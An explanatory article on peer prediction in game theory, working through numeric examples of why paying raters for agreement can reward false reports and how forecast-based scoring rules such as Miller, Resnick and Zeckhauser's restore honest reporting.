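# Why misreporting can pay when no one can check the answer

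## What does honest reporting mean when no one can check the answer?

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules in game theory for collecting information that nobody can check. The person who wants the information, here called the scorer, asks several agents (people or programs) the same question and pays each agent by comparing its report with the reports of others. The aim is to make honesty pay even though the scorer never learns the right answer. The name comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the draft of a paper that appeared in 2005. Many rules have followed, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25.

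### Why the truth may be missing

Ground truth is the correct class of an item, known independently of what the agents report. Often somebody could establish it, but only by doing the work that the reports were meant to save. In peer grading, students mark one another's homework, and Liu and Chen (2018) remark in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that a teacher who already knew which solutions were correct would not need them to. Data labelling has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because checking every label would mean doing the labelling again. In the ESP game, an early online labelling project, two players saw the same image and scored when both typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013) report in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that the game produced labels for over one hundred million images.

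Some answers come too late to base a payment on, such as the outcome of a forecast that the forecaster may not live to see. Lehmann describes a related case in which a firm asks an employee for the chance that it goes bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her when the quarter ends. She gets paid only if the firm survives, so she does best to report a chance of zero, whatever she believes.

Other facts are private. Only the participants in a drug trial know whether they drank alcohol during it, and only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. Some questions have no correct answer. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) gives personal preferences as an example. Many product ratings are nearly the same, because reviewers apply different standards and so a hotel has no single true quality.

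Product ratings also show why someone would pay for reports. Reviewers usually earn nothing, so according to Faltings, in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, reviews come mainly from people who want to promote a product or vent anger about it, and the ratings cluster at the extremes. Payment could attract the average customer, but also people who type anything to collect the money, so the scorer wants the payment to depend on the quality of the report. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, find the same problem in conference reviewing and in the human comparisons of answers that developers use to train language models.

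### The rating example

Miller and colleagues illustrate their method with an example. A product is either High or Low quality, with equal probability. Each rater tries the product and has a good or bad experience. The probability of a good experience is 0.85 if the product is High quality and 0.45 if it is Low.

The prior is the set of probabilities that hold before anyone has tried the product. The rater's signal is her private experience of the product, and her report is what she submits, "high" or "low". The example assumes that the scorer and all the raters know the numbers and agree on them. Miller and colleagues allow the scorer to define a product's type by the experiences it produces, so the example does not need an objective standard of quality. A High product is then one that 85% of its users like.

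Multiplying the prior by the chance of each experience gives the probability of every combination:

| | Good experience | Bad experience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.50 |
| Low | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.650 | 0.350 | 1.00 |

Suppose a rater has a bad experience. Bayes' rule tells her to keep only the column for bad experiences and ask what share of it comes from Low products:

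Pr(Low | bad) = 0.275 / (0.275 + 0.075) = 0.275 / 0.35 ≈ 0.786.

Her best prediction is therefore Low, the class she thinks most probable after seeing her signal. A rater with a good experience predicts High by the same calculation, but with a lower probability of 0.425 / 0.65 ≈ 0.654.

### Two things "honest" can mean

A rater can be honest about what she observed or about what she concludes. In the example, "low" is the honest report in both senses after a bad experience, because the experience points to Low and Low is also the more probable class.

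A rater's signal and her best prediction can differ when the prior is lopsided. Suppose 90% of products are High and everything else stays the same. The probability that a product is High and gives a bad experience is now 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, and the probability that it is Low and gives a bad experience is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. After a bad experience, the rater should therefore believe the product is High with probability 0.135 / 0.19 ≈ 0.711. Her honest report is "low" if the scorer asks for her signal, but "high" if the scorer asks for her best prediction. This happens once the prior for High passes 0.786, because the prior then outweighs the evidence of one bad experience.

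Liu and Chen call the two tasks signal elicitation and prediction elicitation. By a prediction they mean the whole probability, 0.711 here, whereas the best prediction is only the more likely class. A scorer should ask for the best prediction when someone must act on a single rater's report, but will usually want signals when pooling reports from many raters. In the lopsided market, every rater's best prediction is High whatever her experience was, so even a thousand such reports would carry no information about the product.

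Waggoner and Chen build this choice into their formal model. The designer's question comes with a rule that defines which report counts as truthful for each belief an agent might hold. Misreporting then means submitting a different report to raise one's score.

Real observations are also more detailed than "good" or "bad". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* that a grader learns much more from an essay than "high" or "low". If those are the only two reports allowed, somebody has to decide where the line between them falls. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 0.65 out of 1 is honest in reporting "low" if the line is at 0.7 and dishonest if it is at 0.6.

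### Paying for honesty when the truth is available

Honest predictions are easy to reward when the scorer can learn the true class. The scorer can give 1 point for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. A rater who had a bad experience then expects 0.786 points from reporting "low" and 0.214 from reporting "high". A rater who had a good experience expects 0.654 from "high" and 0.346 from "low". Each does best by reporting the class she thinks is more likely.

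This payment rewards raters for reporting the best prediction rather than their signal. In the lopsided market, a rater with a bad experience would earn an average of 0.711 from reporting "high" and only 0.289 from "low". Liu and Chen describe a payment that elicits the signal instead. It divides the reward for a correct report by the prior probability of the reported class, so a correct "low" pays 1 / 0.1 = 10 and a correct "high" pays 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. The rater with a bad experience now expects 2.89 from "low" and 0.79 from "high", while a rater with a good experience still expects more from "high" (1.05) than from "low" (0.56).

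Paying for the correct class also doesn't reveal how sure raters are, since one who is 51% sure of Low submits the same report as one who is 99% sure. To learn this, the scorer has to ask for a probability and pay according to a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment from the stated probabilities and the class that turns out to be correct. The rule is proper if no forecast earns more on average than the forecaster's real belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) classify the payment of 1 for the correct class as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters paid this way have no reason to lie, but they also have no reason to state 0.786 rather than 0.6.

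The idea came from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this property, in 1956.

It is easy to choose a payment rule that rewards exaggeration. An obvious rule would pay the forecaster the probability she gave to the class that proves correct. Our rater believes Low has probability 0.786. If she reports that, her expected payment is 0.786 × 0.786 + 0.214 × 0.214 ≈ 0.663. If she claims to be certain of Low, her expected payment is 0.786.

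The logarithmic rule, which dates back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, repairs this by paying the natural logarithm of that probability. Write q for the forecaster's real belief and p for the one she states, with q_k and p_k the probabilities they give to class k. Her expected score is the sum over the classes of q_k ln p_k. Compare it with what she would expect from stating q:

Σ q_k ln p_k − Σ q_k ln q_k = Σ q_k ln(p_k / q_k) ≤ Σ q_k (p_k / q_k − 1) = Σ p_k − Σ q_k = 1 − 1 = 0.

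The inequality in the middle holds because ln x is less than x − 1 except at x = 1, where they are equal. So any statement that differs from the real belief lowers the expected score. For the rater with a bad experience, stating 0.786 for Low gives an expected score of −0.520, while stating 0.95 gives −0.682 and stating 0.5 gives −0.693. The scores are negative because probabilities are below 1. A scorer can add a constant to every score so that an honest forecaster comes out ahead on average, or multiply every score by the same positive number to raise the stakes. The honest report still has the highest expected score after either change.

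### What the agents are assumed to want

All these calculations assume that the rater wants only the highest expected score. Waggoner and Chen explicitly assume that the players' utility depends on their reward and not on what the designer does with the answers. That is plausible for a stranger labelling images, but much less so for a restaurant owner's cousin, a reviewer paid by a vendor, or an eBay buyer who fears a bad rating in return. Miller and colleagues list such cases, along with raters who want to be nice and raters who worry about how their opinions will make them look. Lehmann's example is a policy adviser with political views, who may slant her advice to get the decision she prefers. Economists treat that as a separate problem with its own theory.

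A scorer can sometimes outweigh an outside interest by paying more for correct reports. For the rater with a bad experience, equal priors and a known truth, honesty raises her expected payment by 0.786 − 0.214 ≈ 0.571 for every unit that a correct report pays. If a vendor offers her 2 units to say "high", the scorer has to pay more than 3.5 units for a correct report to keep her honest. Miller and colleagues propose scaling payments in this way, but the scorer has to guess the size of the bribe, and they warn that larger payments may also induce more effort than the scorer wants to pay for.

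Two further simplifications matter less for the logic but a good deal in practice. The raters are risk neutral, so they value a guaranteed 0.5 and a 50% chance of 1 equally. In the simplest version, looking carefully also takes no effort. Lehmann notes that once it does, an agent whose pay does not depend on the answer has no reason to look carefully.

### From a known truth to a peer

For an agent of this kind, honesty is a dominant strategy under a strictly proper scoring rule. It is best for her whatever the other agents do, because their reports do not affect her payment. Lehmann concludes that a scorer with access to the truth should always use it. Even an occasional check is enough. If the scorer asks for forecasts about ten studies and only one of them may ever be replicated, the small chance of a check reduces all expected payments by the same proportion. Their order does not change,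 so an honest report still has the highest expected payment.

When no check is possible, the scorer can use a peer, another agent whose report on the same item helps determine the first agent's score. The simplest version gives a score of 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they do not. An agent's best report then depends on what its peer does, so the usual standard is that honest reporting be an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. This is a weaker guarantee, because honest reporting can be an equilibrium and still be a mistake for an agent whose peer is lying. It can also be an empty guarantee. Miller and colleagues observe that if every score is zero, every set of strategies is an equilibrium, including honesty. They therefore look for a strict equilibrium, in which an agent who alone departs from honesty does worse.

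What a peer's report can reveal depends on how the agents' errors are related. The standard assumption is conditional independence: once the true class is given, one agent's errors say nothing about another's. For signals s₁ and s₂ and true class y,

Pr(s₁, s₂ | y) = Pr(s₁ | y) × Pr(s₂ | y).

In the rating example, the probability that two raters both have a bad experience is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for a High product and 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 for a Low product. The assumption fails if, for example, both raters read the same misleading review beforehand.

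The two experiences are independent given the product's class, but for someone who cannot see the class, one bad experience makes the other more likely. Averaged over High and Low products, two raters of the same product both have a bad experience with probability 0.1625, compared with 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 for raters of two unrelated products. This correlation is the only information a scorer without ground truth can use.

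## Why does paying for agreement make a false report worth more?

The agreement payment is 1 if an agent's report matches her peer's and 0 otherwise, so an agent who wants the highest expected payment submits the report her peer is most likely to submit. That report can differ from what she observed and from what she believes.

Take the rater who has had a bad experience, and suppose that her peer honestly reports his own experience of the same product. She is 78.6% sure that the product is Low. But 45% of the people who try a Low product have a good experience, and so do 85% of those who try a High one. The chance that her peer reports "high" is therefore

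Pr(peer reports "high" | bad) = 0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.536.

She expects to earn 0.536 by reporting "high" and 0.464 by reporting "low". The "high" report pays more, but it contradicts her experience and she thinks it is probably false. Miller and colleagues use these numbers to show that a scorer should not simply pay raters for matching.

This happens because users of a High product agree with one another much more than users of a Low product do. If the product is Low, its users split 55 to 45, so "low" is only 10 percentage points more likely to match than "high". If the product is High, "high" is 70 points more likely to match. The rater believes the product is Low with probability 0.786 and High with probability 0.214, so the expected advantage is 0.786 × 0.10 ≈ 0.079 for "low" and 0.214 × 0.70 ≈ 0.150 for "high". She therefore gains about 0.071 by falsely reporting "high".

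A rater with a good experience faces no such conflict, since she expects 0.712 from reporting "high" and 0.288 from reporting "low". When her peers are honest, a rater who always reports "high" earns an average of 0.65 per product over many products, while an honest rater earns 0.625.

Larger payments don't help, because they multiply the expected rewards for true and false reports by the same amount. A different attitude to risk doesn't help either, because each agreement score takes only two values, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. On a single question, anyone who prefers more money to less therefore picks the report most likely to match.

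Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in the rating example, and small departures from it strengthen the incentive to misreport. If more than one in eleven of the raters with bad experiences switches to "high", fewer than half of the reports on a Low product are "low", and even a rater who is certain that the product is Low does better to report "high". If they all switch, all reports match and the scorer learns nothing.

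Miller and colleagues expect the same of an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. She will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would lead her to hide what happened. Lehmann describes agreement payments as disguised games of guessing the majority opinion. He notes an exception for people who wrongly assume that most others share their view, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. A small bias would be enough in the rating example, because the rater with a bad experience would report "low" if she put the chance of another bad experience at 0.51 instead of the correct 0.464.

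### How sure does an agent have to be?

The same reasoning gives a condition for any question with two classes, A and B. Let the peer report B with probability b₁ when B is true and with probability b₀ when A is true. Assume b₁ > b₀, so that the peer's report carries some information. An agent who gives B probability π expects her peer to report B with probability

π b₁ + (1 − π) b₀.

She gains by reporting B only if this exceeds 1/2. Solving for π gives

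π > (1/2 − b₀) / (b₁ − b₀).

In the rating example, let B be Low. Honest peers report "low" with probability b₁ = 0.55 for a Low product and b₀ = 0.15 for a High one, so the threshold is 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875. A rater who puts the probability of Low between 0.5 and 0.875 thinks Low is more likely than High but earns more by reporting "high".

After one bad experience, she believes Low with probability only 0.786. If she tried the product twice and had two independent bad experiences, that probability would be 0.15125 / 0.1625 ≈ 0.931. She would then expect 0.522 from "low", and honesty would pay. Agreement payments therefore still allow some negative reports, but a rater needs much stronger evidence to gain from reporting "low" than from reporting "high". She gains by reporting "high" whenever she gives High a probability above 0.125.

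The formula assumes conditional independence and takes the peer's behaviour as given. b₁ and b₀ describe what peers report, regardless of what they observed or believe, so both values change when peers start to misreport.

### The expert who is paid to be wrong

If b₁ is below 1/2, the threshold is above 1, so honestly reporting B isn't worthwhile even for someone who is certain of it. Suppose B is a fault that ordinary inspectors often overlook. They report it in 40% of the items that have it and in 10% of those that don't, so b₁ = 0.4 and b₀ = 0.1. The threshold is 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33.

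An expert who can see the fault with certainty expects to earn 0.4 by reporting it and 0.6 by denying it, or about 40 versus 60 over a hundred faulty items. Under this payment, her extra skill is useful only for predicting more precisely what her less skilled peers are likely to say.

The ordinary inspectors' reports are still informative. These inspectors report the fault four times as often when it is there as when it is not, so a scorer with many honest reports on each item could easily separate items with a 40% reporting rate from items with a 10% rate. But paying for agreement discourages those honest reports.

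The expert's position gets worse if the scorer tries to solve the problem by comparing each agent with the majority of several peers. If the inspectors err independently, the majority of three reports the fault in 35% of faulty items, and the majority of 101 reports it in about 2%. Waggoner and Chen mention this variant for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay.

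In the rating example, a large panel has the opposite effect, because 55% of the users of a Low product have a bad experience. A majority of 101 honest raters would report "low" for about 84% of Low products and almost no High ones. A rater with a bad experience would then expect about 0.66 from reporting "low", so honesty would earn her more. With a panel of three, "low" would still earn only 0.465, so her incentive would barely change. Comparing reports with the majority's helps when most peers recognise each class and the panel is large enough, but it does harm when most peers fail to recognise one of the classes.

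### When peers err equally often in both classes

Agreement payments work better if peers are equally accurate in both classes. Let them report the true class with probability a, where a is above 1/2, so that b₁ = a and b₀ = 1 − a. The threshold becomes

(a − 1/2) / (2a − 1) = 1/2.

The agent then earns more by reporting whichever class she thinks more likely, just as she would if the scorer knew the truth, though her expected payment is lower because her peer is sometimes wrong. In the formula, this happens only when b₁ + b₀ = 1. Agents report B too rarely if the sum is smaller, as it is for Low in the rating example, and too often if it is larger.

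A payment that rewards the best prediction can still suppress the signal. Suppose 90% of products are High and each rater's experience points to the right class with probability 0.8. After a bad experience, the probability that the product is High is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

If her peer reports his experience honestly, he will say "high" with probability 0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.2 ≈ 0.615. She therefore reports "high" too, which is her honest best prediction of his report but doesn't tell the scorer about her bad experience. With equal error rates, paying for agreement rewards raters for reporting a bad experience only if their accuracy exceeds the prior probability of High.

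*Truth Serums for Massively Crowdsourced Evaluation Tasks* (Kamble, Marn and colleagues, 2016) explains why paying for agreement nevertheless comes close to rewarding honesty in many applications. An agent with no other information will often think that her peer has most likely reached the same answer. She is tempted to misreport when she believes that her answer is unpopular.

Even when peers' error rates are equal across classes, misreporting can still pay if their errors are correlated. Suppose peers correctly label 80% of the items in each class, but the other 20% look like the wrong class to every ordinary rater. An expert who recognises one of these misleading items knows both the correct answer and the mistake her peer will make. She earns 1 if she reports that mistake and nothing if she reports the correct answer.

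### More than two classes

With several classes, the agent needs the probability that her peer reports class j when the true class is k. Call it c(j | k). If she gives class k probability π_k, her expected payment for reporting j is

Σ π_k c(j | k), summed over all classes k.

She reports the class with the largest sum. Suppose there are K classes, peers are right with probability a in every class, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong answers. Then reporting j pays π_j a + (1 − π_j)(1 − a)/(K − 1), which increases with π_j whenever a is above 1/K. An honest prediction therefore earns the most under that condition, even if peers are usually wrong. With five classes and an accuracy of 0.3, an expert who is certain of the answer expects to earn 0.3 by reporting it and 0.175 by reporting any other class, because the peers' errors are not concentrated on one wrong answer.

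When errors do gather on one answer, an agent can earn more by reporting a class it knows to be false. Suppose a product can be Poor, Fair or Good. A rater has ruled out Fair, and gives Poor a probability of 0.6 and Good a probability of 0.4. Her peer recognises a Poor or a Good product 60% of the time and otherwise reports "fair". Her chance of matching the peer is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if she reports "poor", 0.24 if she reports "good" and 0.40 if she reports "fair". The grade she has ruled out therefore has the highest expected payment, even though her peer is right more often than not about both grades she considers possible.

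A scorer who wants signals can pay for agreement when the signals are self-dominating, meaning that an agent who observes a signal always thinks her peer's most likely signal is the same one. Zhang and colleagues show that honest reporting is then an equilibrium. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, expect this condition to hold when people observe practically the same thing, such as the temperature at one place and time or the number of customers in a restaurant at a given moment. They consider it too strong for product reviews, where a dissatisfied customer of a well-reputed product may reasonably conclude that he received a bad sample.

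The rating example fails this test because, even after a bad experience, the rater still thinks her peer is more likely to have a good one. It passes a weaker test, which requires signals to be self-predicting. A signal is self-predicting if the peer is more likely to observe it when the rater has observed it than when she has observed any other signal. A rater with a bad experience puts her peer's chance of a bad experience at 46.4%, compared with 28.8% for a rater with a good one. A bad experience therefore raises her estimate, but not enough to make a bad report the one most likely to match.

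Even self-dominating signals may not be enough to keep reports honest when observations are more detailed than the available reports. Frongillo and colleagues give an example that fits essay grading. Each grader's impression is the sum of a quality that all graders perceive and a personal error, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher asks for "high" if the impression is above 0.1 and "low" otherwise. If graders knew only which side of the line their impression was on, they would be honest, because a grader above the line expects a peer to be above it with probability 0.64, and one below it expects a peer to be below it with probability 0.69.

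But a grader whose impression is 0.11 should assume that about half of it is personal error and expect her peer's impression to be around 0.055. Her peer is then slightly more likely to be below the line than above it, so she reports "low". Once graders near the line do this, the effective line moves up, perhaps to 0.13, and the graders just above the new line have the same reason to switch. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that the line would keep rising until everyone reported "low". Only a line at exactly 0 is an equilibrium, and any small error would start it moving up or down.

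### Common knowledge

Most of the calculations above assume that the peer is honest. But the peer has the same incentive to predict the agent's report, and each may reason about the other's reasoning. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) shows that agreement payments have an equilibrium in which both players answer from their common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

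Their model starts with a list of possible states of the world. Each player's partition groups together the states she cannot tell apart. The common-knowledge partition is the most detailed grouping that keeps together any two states that at least one player cannot tell apart.

Suppose a picture shows a cat with probability 0.5, a dachshund with probability 0.2 or a terrier with probability 0.3. A novice can tell cats from dogs but knows nothing about breeds. A dog breeder recognises all three.

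| | States that the player cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Novice | {cat}, {dachshund, terrier} |
| Breeder | {cat}, {dachshund}, {terrier} |
| Common knowledge | {cat}, {dachshund, terrier} |

The scorer asks which of the three animals is in the picture and pays for agreement. A novice who sees a dog answers "terrier", since a dog is a terrier with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A breeder who sees a dachshund knows that "terrier" is wrong, but also knows that the novice will say it, so she earns 1 from "terrier" and 0 from "dachshund". Both players therefore answer "terrier" for every dog, as if the breeder knew no more than the novice.

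Waggoner and Chen prove that such an equilibrium exists for any question and any partitions. In every state, both players have the same common knowledge, so they reach the same answer from it. A player who alone switches to a different answer no longer matches the other, which makes the equilibrium strict.

They also prove that no other payment rule can guarantee more without restricting what the players may know. In the breeder example, the novice sees no difference between a dachshund and a terrier and so behaves the same way with both. Since payments depend only on reports, the breeder's expected payment for any given report is the same for both dogs. No rule can therefore make "dachshund" her only best report when she sees a dachshund and "terrier" her only best report when she sees a terrier. Payment rules that do collect private signals have to assume that such cases don't arise. Miller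 and colleagues, for instance, assume that each signal leads a rater to a different expectation about her peer's signal.

This result concerns what a scorer can guarantee without knowing anything about the agents. In favourable conditions, paying for agreement can reveal more than common knowledge. For example, two raters with equal priors and 80% accuracy do not know each other's experience, but each expects an honest report to match the other's with probability 0.68, and honesty is a strict equilibrium.

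In less favourable conditions, reasoning about the other player can lead both players to an answer that is usually wrong. Waggoner and Chen give an example with three states, which we retell with their numbers as a story about a product. The product is sound with probability 0.40, has a hidden defect with probability 0.35 and has a visible defect with probability 0.25. A sound product counts as High and a defective one as Low. A tester's instrument detects every defect but doesn't show whether customers would notice it. A customer notices only visible defects.

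A customer who sees nothing wrong believes that the product is High with probability 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53 and honestly reports "high". When the tester finds a defect, the chance that the customer has missed it is 0.35 / 0.60 ≈ 0.58, so the tester also reports "high". The tester now reports "high" whether or not there is a defect. A customer who sees a defect works this out and reports "high" too. Both call every product High, even though 60% are Low and both know the product is Low when the customer can see the defect. Their reports would also match every time if they always reported "low", which is the answer their common knowledge supports, but their reasoning leads them to "high". Waggoner and Chen extend the example to cases in which the answer that neither player gives is almost always true.

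The result depends on what the scorer asks. If the scorer asks for the probability that the product is Low and pays a fixed amount minus the squared difference between the two answers, each player's best report is her expectation of the other's report. Waggoner and Chen show that this reasoning always leads to the common-knowledge answer. A tester who finds a defect starts at 1, moves to 0.689 after allowing for the customer's best reply, then to 0.620, and approaches 0.60, the correct prior probability. The scorer still learns nothing about the particular product.

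The economist Keynes described similar reasoning in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, using the example of a newspaper competition. Readers chose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choice came closest to the average preferences of all competitors. Each reader therefore tried to predict what average opinion expected average opinion to be. Keynes used the competition to explain why professional investors would refuse to pay 25 for something they thought was worth 30 if they expected the market to value it at 20 three months later. The rater in the first example can use simpler reasoning, because she gains by misreporting even when her peer is honest and doesn't think strategically.

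### Why the ESP game still produced useful labels

The ESP game rewarded only agreement, and its designers didn't ask players to describe the image. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish report that 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images in the first four months. When they searched for ten randomly chosen labels, every image they retrieved fitted the label. They also showed 20 labelled images to 15 people who had not played. On average, these people said they would use about 85% of an image's labels to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and they found only 1.7% of the labels unrelated to the image.

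One reason is that the image was the only thing the players knew they shared, because the game paired strangers at random and didn't let them communicate. The easiest way to match was to name something everyone could see in it.

The answers to this task also differ from those in the rating example, because many labels can be true of the same image. Waggoner and Chen give the example of a player who recognises a woodcock but types "bird" because she expects that her partner won't know the species. "Bird" is the more popular answer, but it is still true. A rater who moves from "low" to "high" has no less specific answer that would still be true. Paying for agreement therefore mainly makes reports less detailed when true answers range from general to specific, but it can make them false when the answers exclude one another.

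Von Ahn and Dabbish tried to recover some detail with taboo words. Once a pair had agreed on a word for an image, later pairs could not use it, and the list could grow to six words. This pushed players beyond first choices such as "man" or "picture". They also proposed separate rooms for particular groups. Students might label a photograph of a professor at their university with the professor's name, while a random player might type "man". This fits the theory well, because what is common knowledge depends on who is playing. Waggoner and Chen likewise suggest that a group of experts could produce expert answers.

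The taboo words didn't fully solve the problem. For *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic wrote a program that played without looking at the image and predicted the next label from the labels already there. It matched its human partner on 69% of all images and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Von Ahn and Dabbish had tested the labels and found them appropriate, but the program's success shows that many added little, because anyone with the earlier labels could have guessed them. In the same data, 81% of the images labelled "guy" were also labelled "man".

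Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, explain this behaviour with a model in which each player chooses how much effort to make, then decides in which order to type the words that come to mind. Low effort brings only the most common words to mind, while high effort draws on the whole vocabulary. If all matches earn the same and players want to match quickly, it is an equilibrium for both players to make little effort and type the most common words first. Low effort is the better choice even if the partner makes more effort, as long as the partner also starts with common words.

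If players prefer matches on rare words, for instance because such matches earn more points, the order reverses and typing the rarest words first is an equilibrium. With a large enough bonus for rarity, high effort can also be an equilibrium. Google's version of the game gave more points for more descriptive labels. But according to Jain and Parkes, Weber and colleagues thought the difference was too small, and players continued to agree on colours, synonyms and generic words.

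## How can payment on a single question make honesty pay?

An agreement payment fails in the rating example because "high" is the report most likely to match the peer's, even when the rater's experience was bad. Miller and colleagues instead pay each rater according to how well their report predicts a peer's. The scorer uses the rater's report to calculate how likely the peer is to make each possible report, then scores this forecast against the peer's actual report.

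If a rater reports "high", the scorer forecasts that her peer will report "high" with probability 0.712. If she reports "low", the forecast is 0.536. Under the logarithmic rule, she receives the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual report:

| | Peer reports "high" | Peer reports "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports "high" | ln 0.712 ≈ −0.340 | ln 0.288 ≈ −1.243 |
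| Rater reports "low" | ln 0.536 ≈ −0.624 | ln 0.464 ≈ −0.767 |

A rater with a bad experience expects an honest peer to report "high" with probability 0.536, so her expected scores are

"low": 0.536 × (−0.624) + 0.464 × (−0.767) ≈ −0.691
"high": 0.536 × (−0.340) + 0.464 × (−1.243) ≈ −0.760.

Honesty now earns her 0.069 more. A rater with a good experience also does better by being honest, scoring −0.601 for reporting "high" and −0.665 for reporting "low". The 2004 draft gives −0.75 instead of −0.760 because it rounds the probabilities first. It also misprints the probability 0.71 as 0.51 in one line, but the calculation that follows uses 0.71.

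Under this table, a rater who reports "low" earns slightly more when her peer disagrees with her than when he agrees. Compared with reporting "high", reporting "low" earns her 0.284 less if her peer says "high" and 0.476 more if he says "low". Reporting "high" therefore pays better only if she thinks her peer will say "high" with probability above 0.476 / (0.284 + 0.476) ≈ 0.626. Raters put this probability at 0.712 after a good experience and 0.536 after a bad one. Both beliefs were above the agreement payment's cut-off of 0.5, but the new cut-off lies between them.

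### Why the forecast rule works

The argument holds for any number of signals. We write g(t | s) for the probability that the peer observes t when the rater has observed s.

1. Suppose the peer is honest, so that he reports what he observes. A rater who has observed s then expects him to report t with probability g(t | s).
2. If she reports a, she receives ln g(t | a) when the peer reports t. Her expected payment is Σ g(t | s) ln g(t | a), summed over all t.
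3. This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes one set of probabilities, g(t | s), and states another, g(t | a). The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so the expected score is highest only when the two sets are the same.
4. If different signals always lead to different forecasts, the two sets are the same only when a = s. Her signal is then her only best report. The same reasoning applies to her peer, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

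Any other strictly proper scoring rule would also work. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts the scorer's arithmetic and expects her peer to be honest.

Miller and colleagues call the condition in step 4 stochastic relevance. The rating example satisfies it because High and Low products don't produce good experiences equally often. Two signals could lead to exactly the same forecast only by coincidence, and almost any small change in the prior would make the forecasts differ.

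The reward for honesty shrinks as the forecasts get closer, so forecasts that are nearly equal are still a problem. In the lopsided market, where 90% of products are High, the forecasts are 0.828 after "high" and 0.734 after "low". A rater with a bad experience gains only 0.027 by being honest. She still reports "low", although she believes the product is High with probability 0.711. The rule therefore rewards raters for reporting their signals rather than their best predictions.

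The scorer also has to make trying the product worthwhile. In the original example, a rater who reports "high" without trying it expects a payment of −0.656, while one who tries it and reports honestly expects −0.632. If trying the product takes 1 unit of effort, the scorer has to multiply the payments by more than 41 to make up for it. The highest and lowest payments are then about 37 units apart, and adding a constant to every payment doesn't narrow this gap.

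Unlike the agreement payment, this rule has more than two possible payments, so a rater's dislike of risk can change which report is best for her. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets, so that the score sets the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize.

When raters report one after another, the scorer can compare each with the next and update the forecasts after every report. But the last rater has no one after her to be compared with, so she has no reason to be honest. The rater before her then has no honest report to be compared with, and every earlier rater can lose the incentive in the same way. Miller and colleagues prevent this by scoring the last three raters against one another in a ring and keeping their reports secret until all three have reported.

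### When the scorer's numbers are wrong

The proof assumes that the scorer's forecast matches the rater's own. Suppose the scorer thinks half of all products are High, while the raters know that 90% are. A rater with a bad experience expects her peer to report "high" with probability 0.734. This is above the scorer's cut-off of 0.626, so her expected score is higher if she reports "high" (−0.580) than "low" (−0.662).

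With the scorer's prior fixed at one half, honesty remains an equilibrium as long as the true share of High products is between about 29% and 74%. That margin is wide, but the example has only two possible reports and a fairly informative experience. *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* (Jurca and Faltings, 2011) cites earlier findings that payments can tolerate only small errors in the scorer's assumptions, and that tolerating even small errors can require vastly higher rewards.

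A simpler rule shows what happens as the error grows. The scorer assumes that a share P of all reports will be "high" and pays 1/P when two "high" reports match and 1/(1 − P) when two "low" reports match. Rare answers therefore earn more. Radanovic and Faltings (2018), in *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, describe three phases, which are easy to calculate for the rating example:

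| Scorer's assumed share of "high" | What raters report |
|---|---|
| Below 0.536 | "high", whatever they experienced |
| Between 0.536 and 0.712 | their real experience |
| Above 0.712 | "low", whatever they experienced |

The correct share is 0.65, which is in the honest range. The agreement payment is the same rule with P = 0.5, apart from a constant factor. It fails because it treats both answers as equally common.

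Radanovic and Faltings let the scorer find a suitable P by trial. Two reports disagree most often when raters are honest, so the scorer tries several values of P on successive groups and increasingly uses the one that produces the most disagreement. Some groups will misreport during the search, but the expected number of dishonest reports grows only with the logarithm of the number of raters. They prove that no rule can improve on this rate if it collects only signals and works with such limited knowledge.

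Miller and colleagues expected scorers to estimate the prior from past ratings. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, object that this is circular. If people gave those ratings honestly without a payment rule, the scorer doesn't need a payment rule, and if they didn't, the scorer can't learn the correct prior from the ratings.

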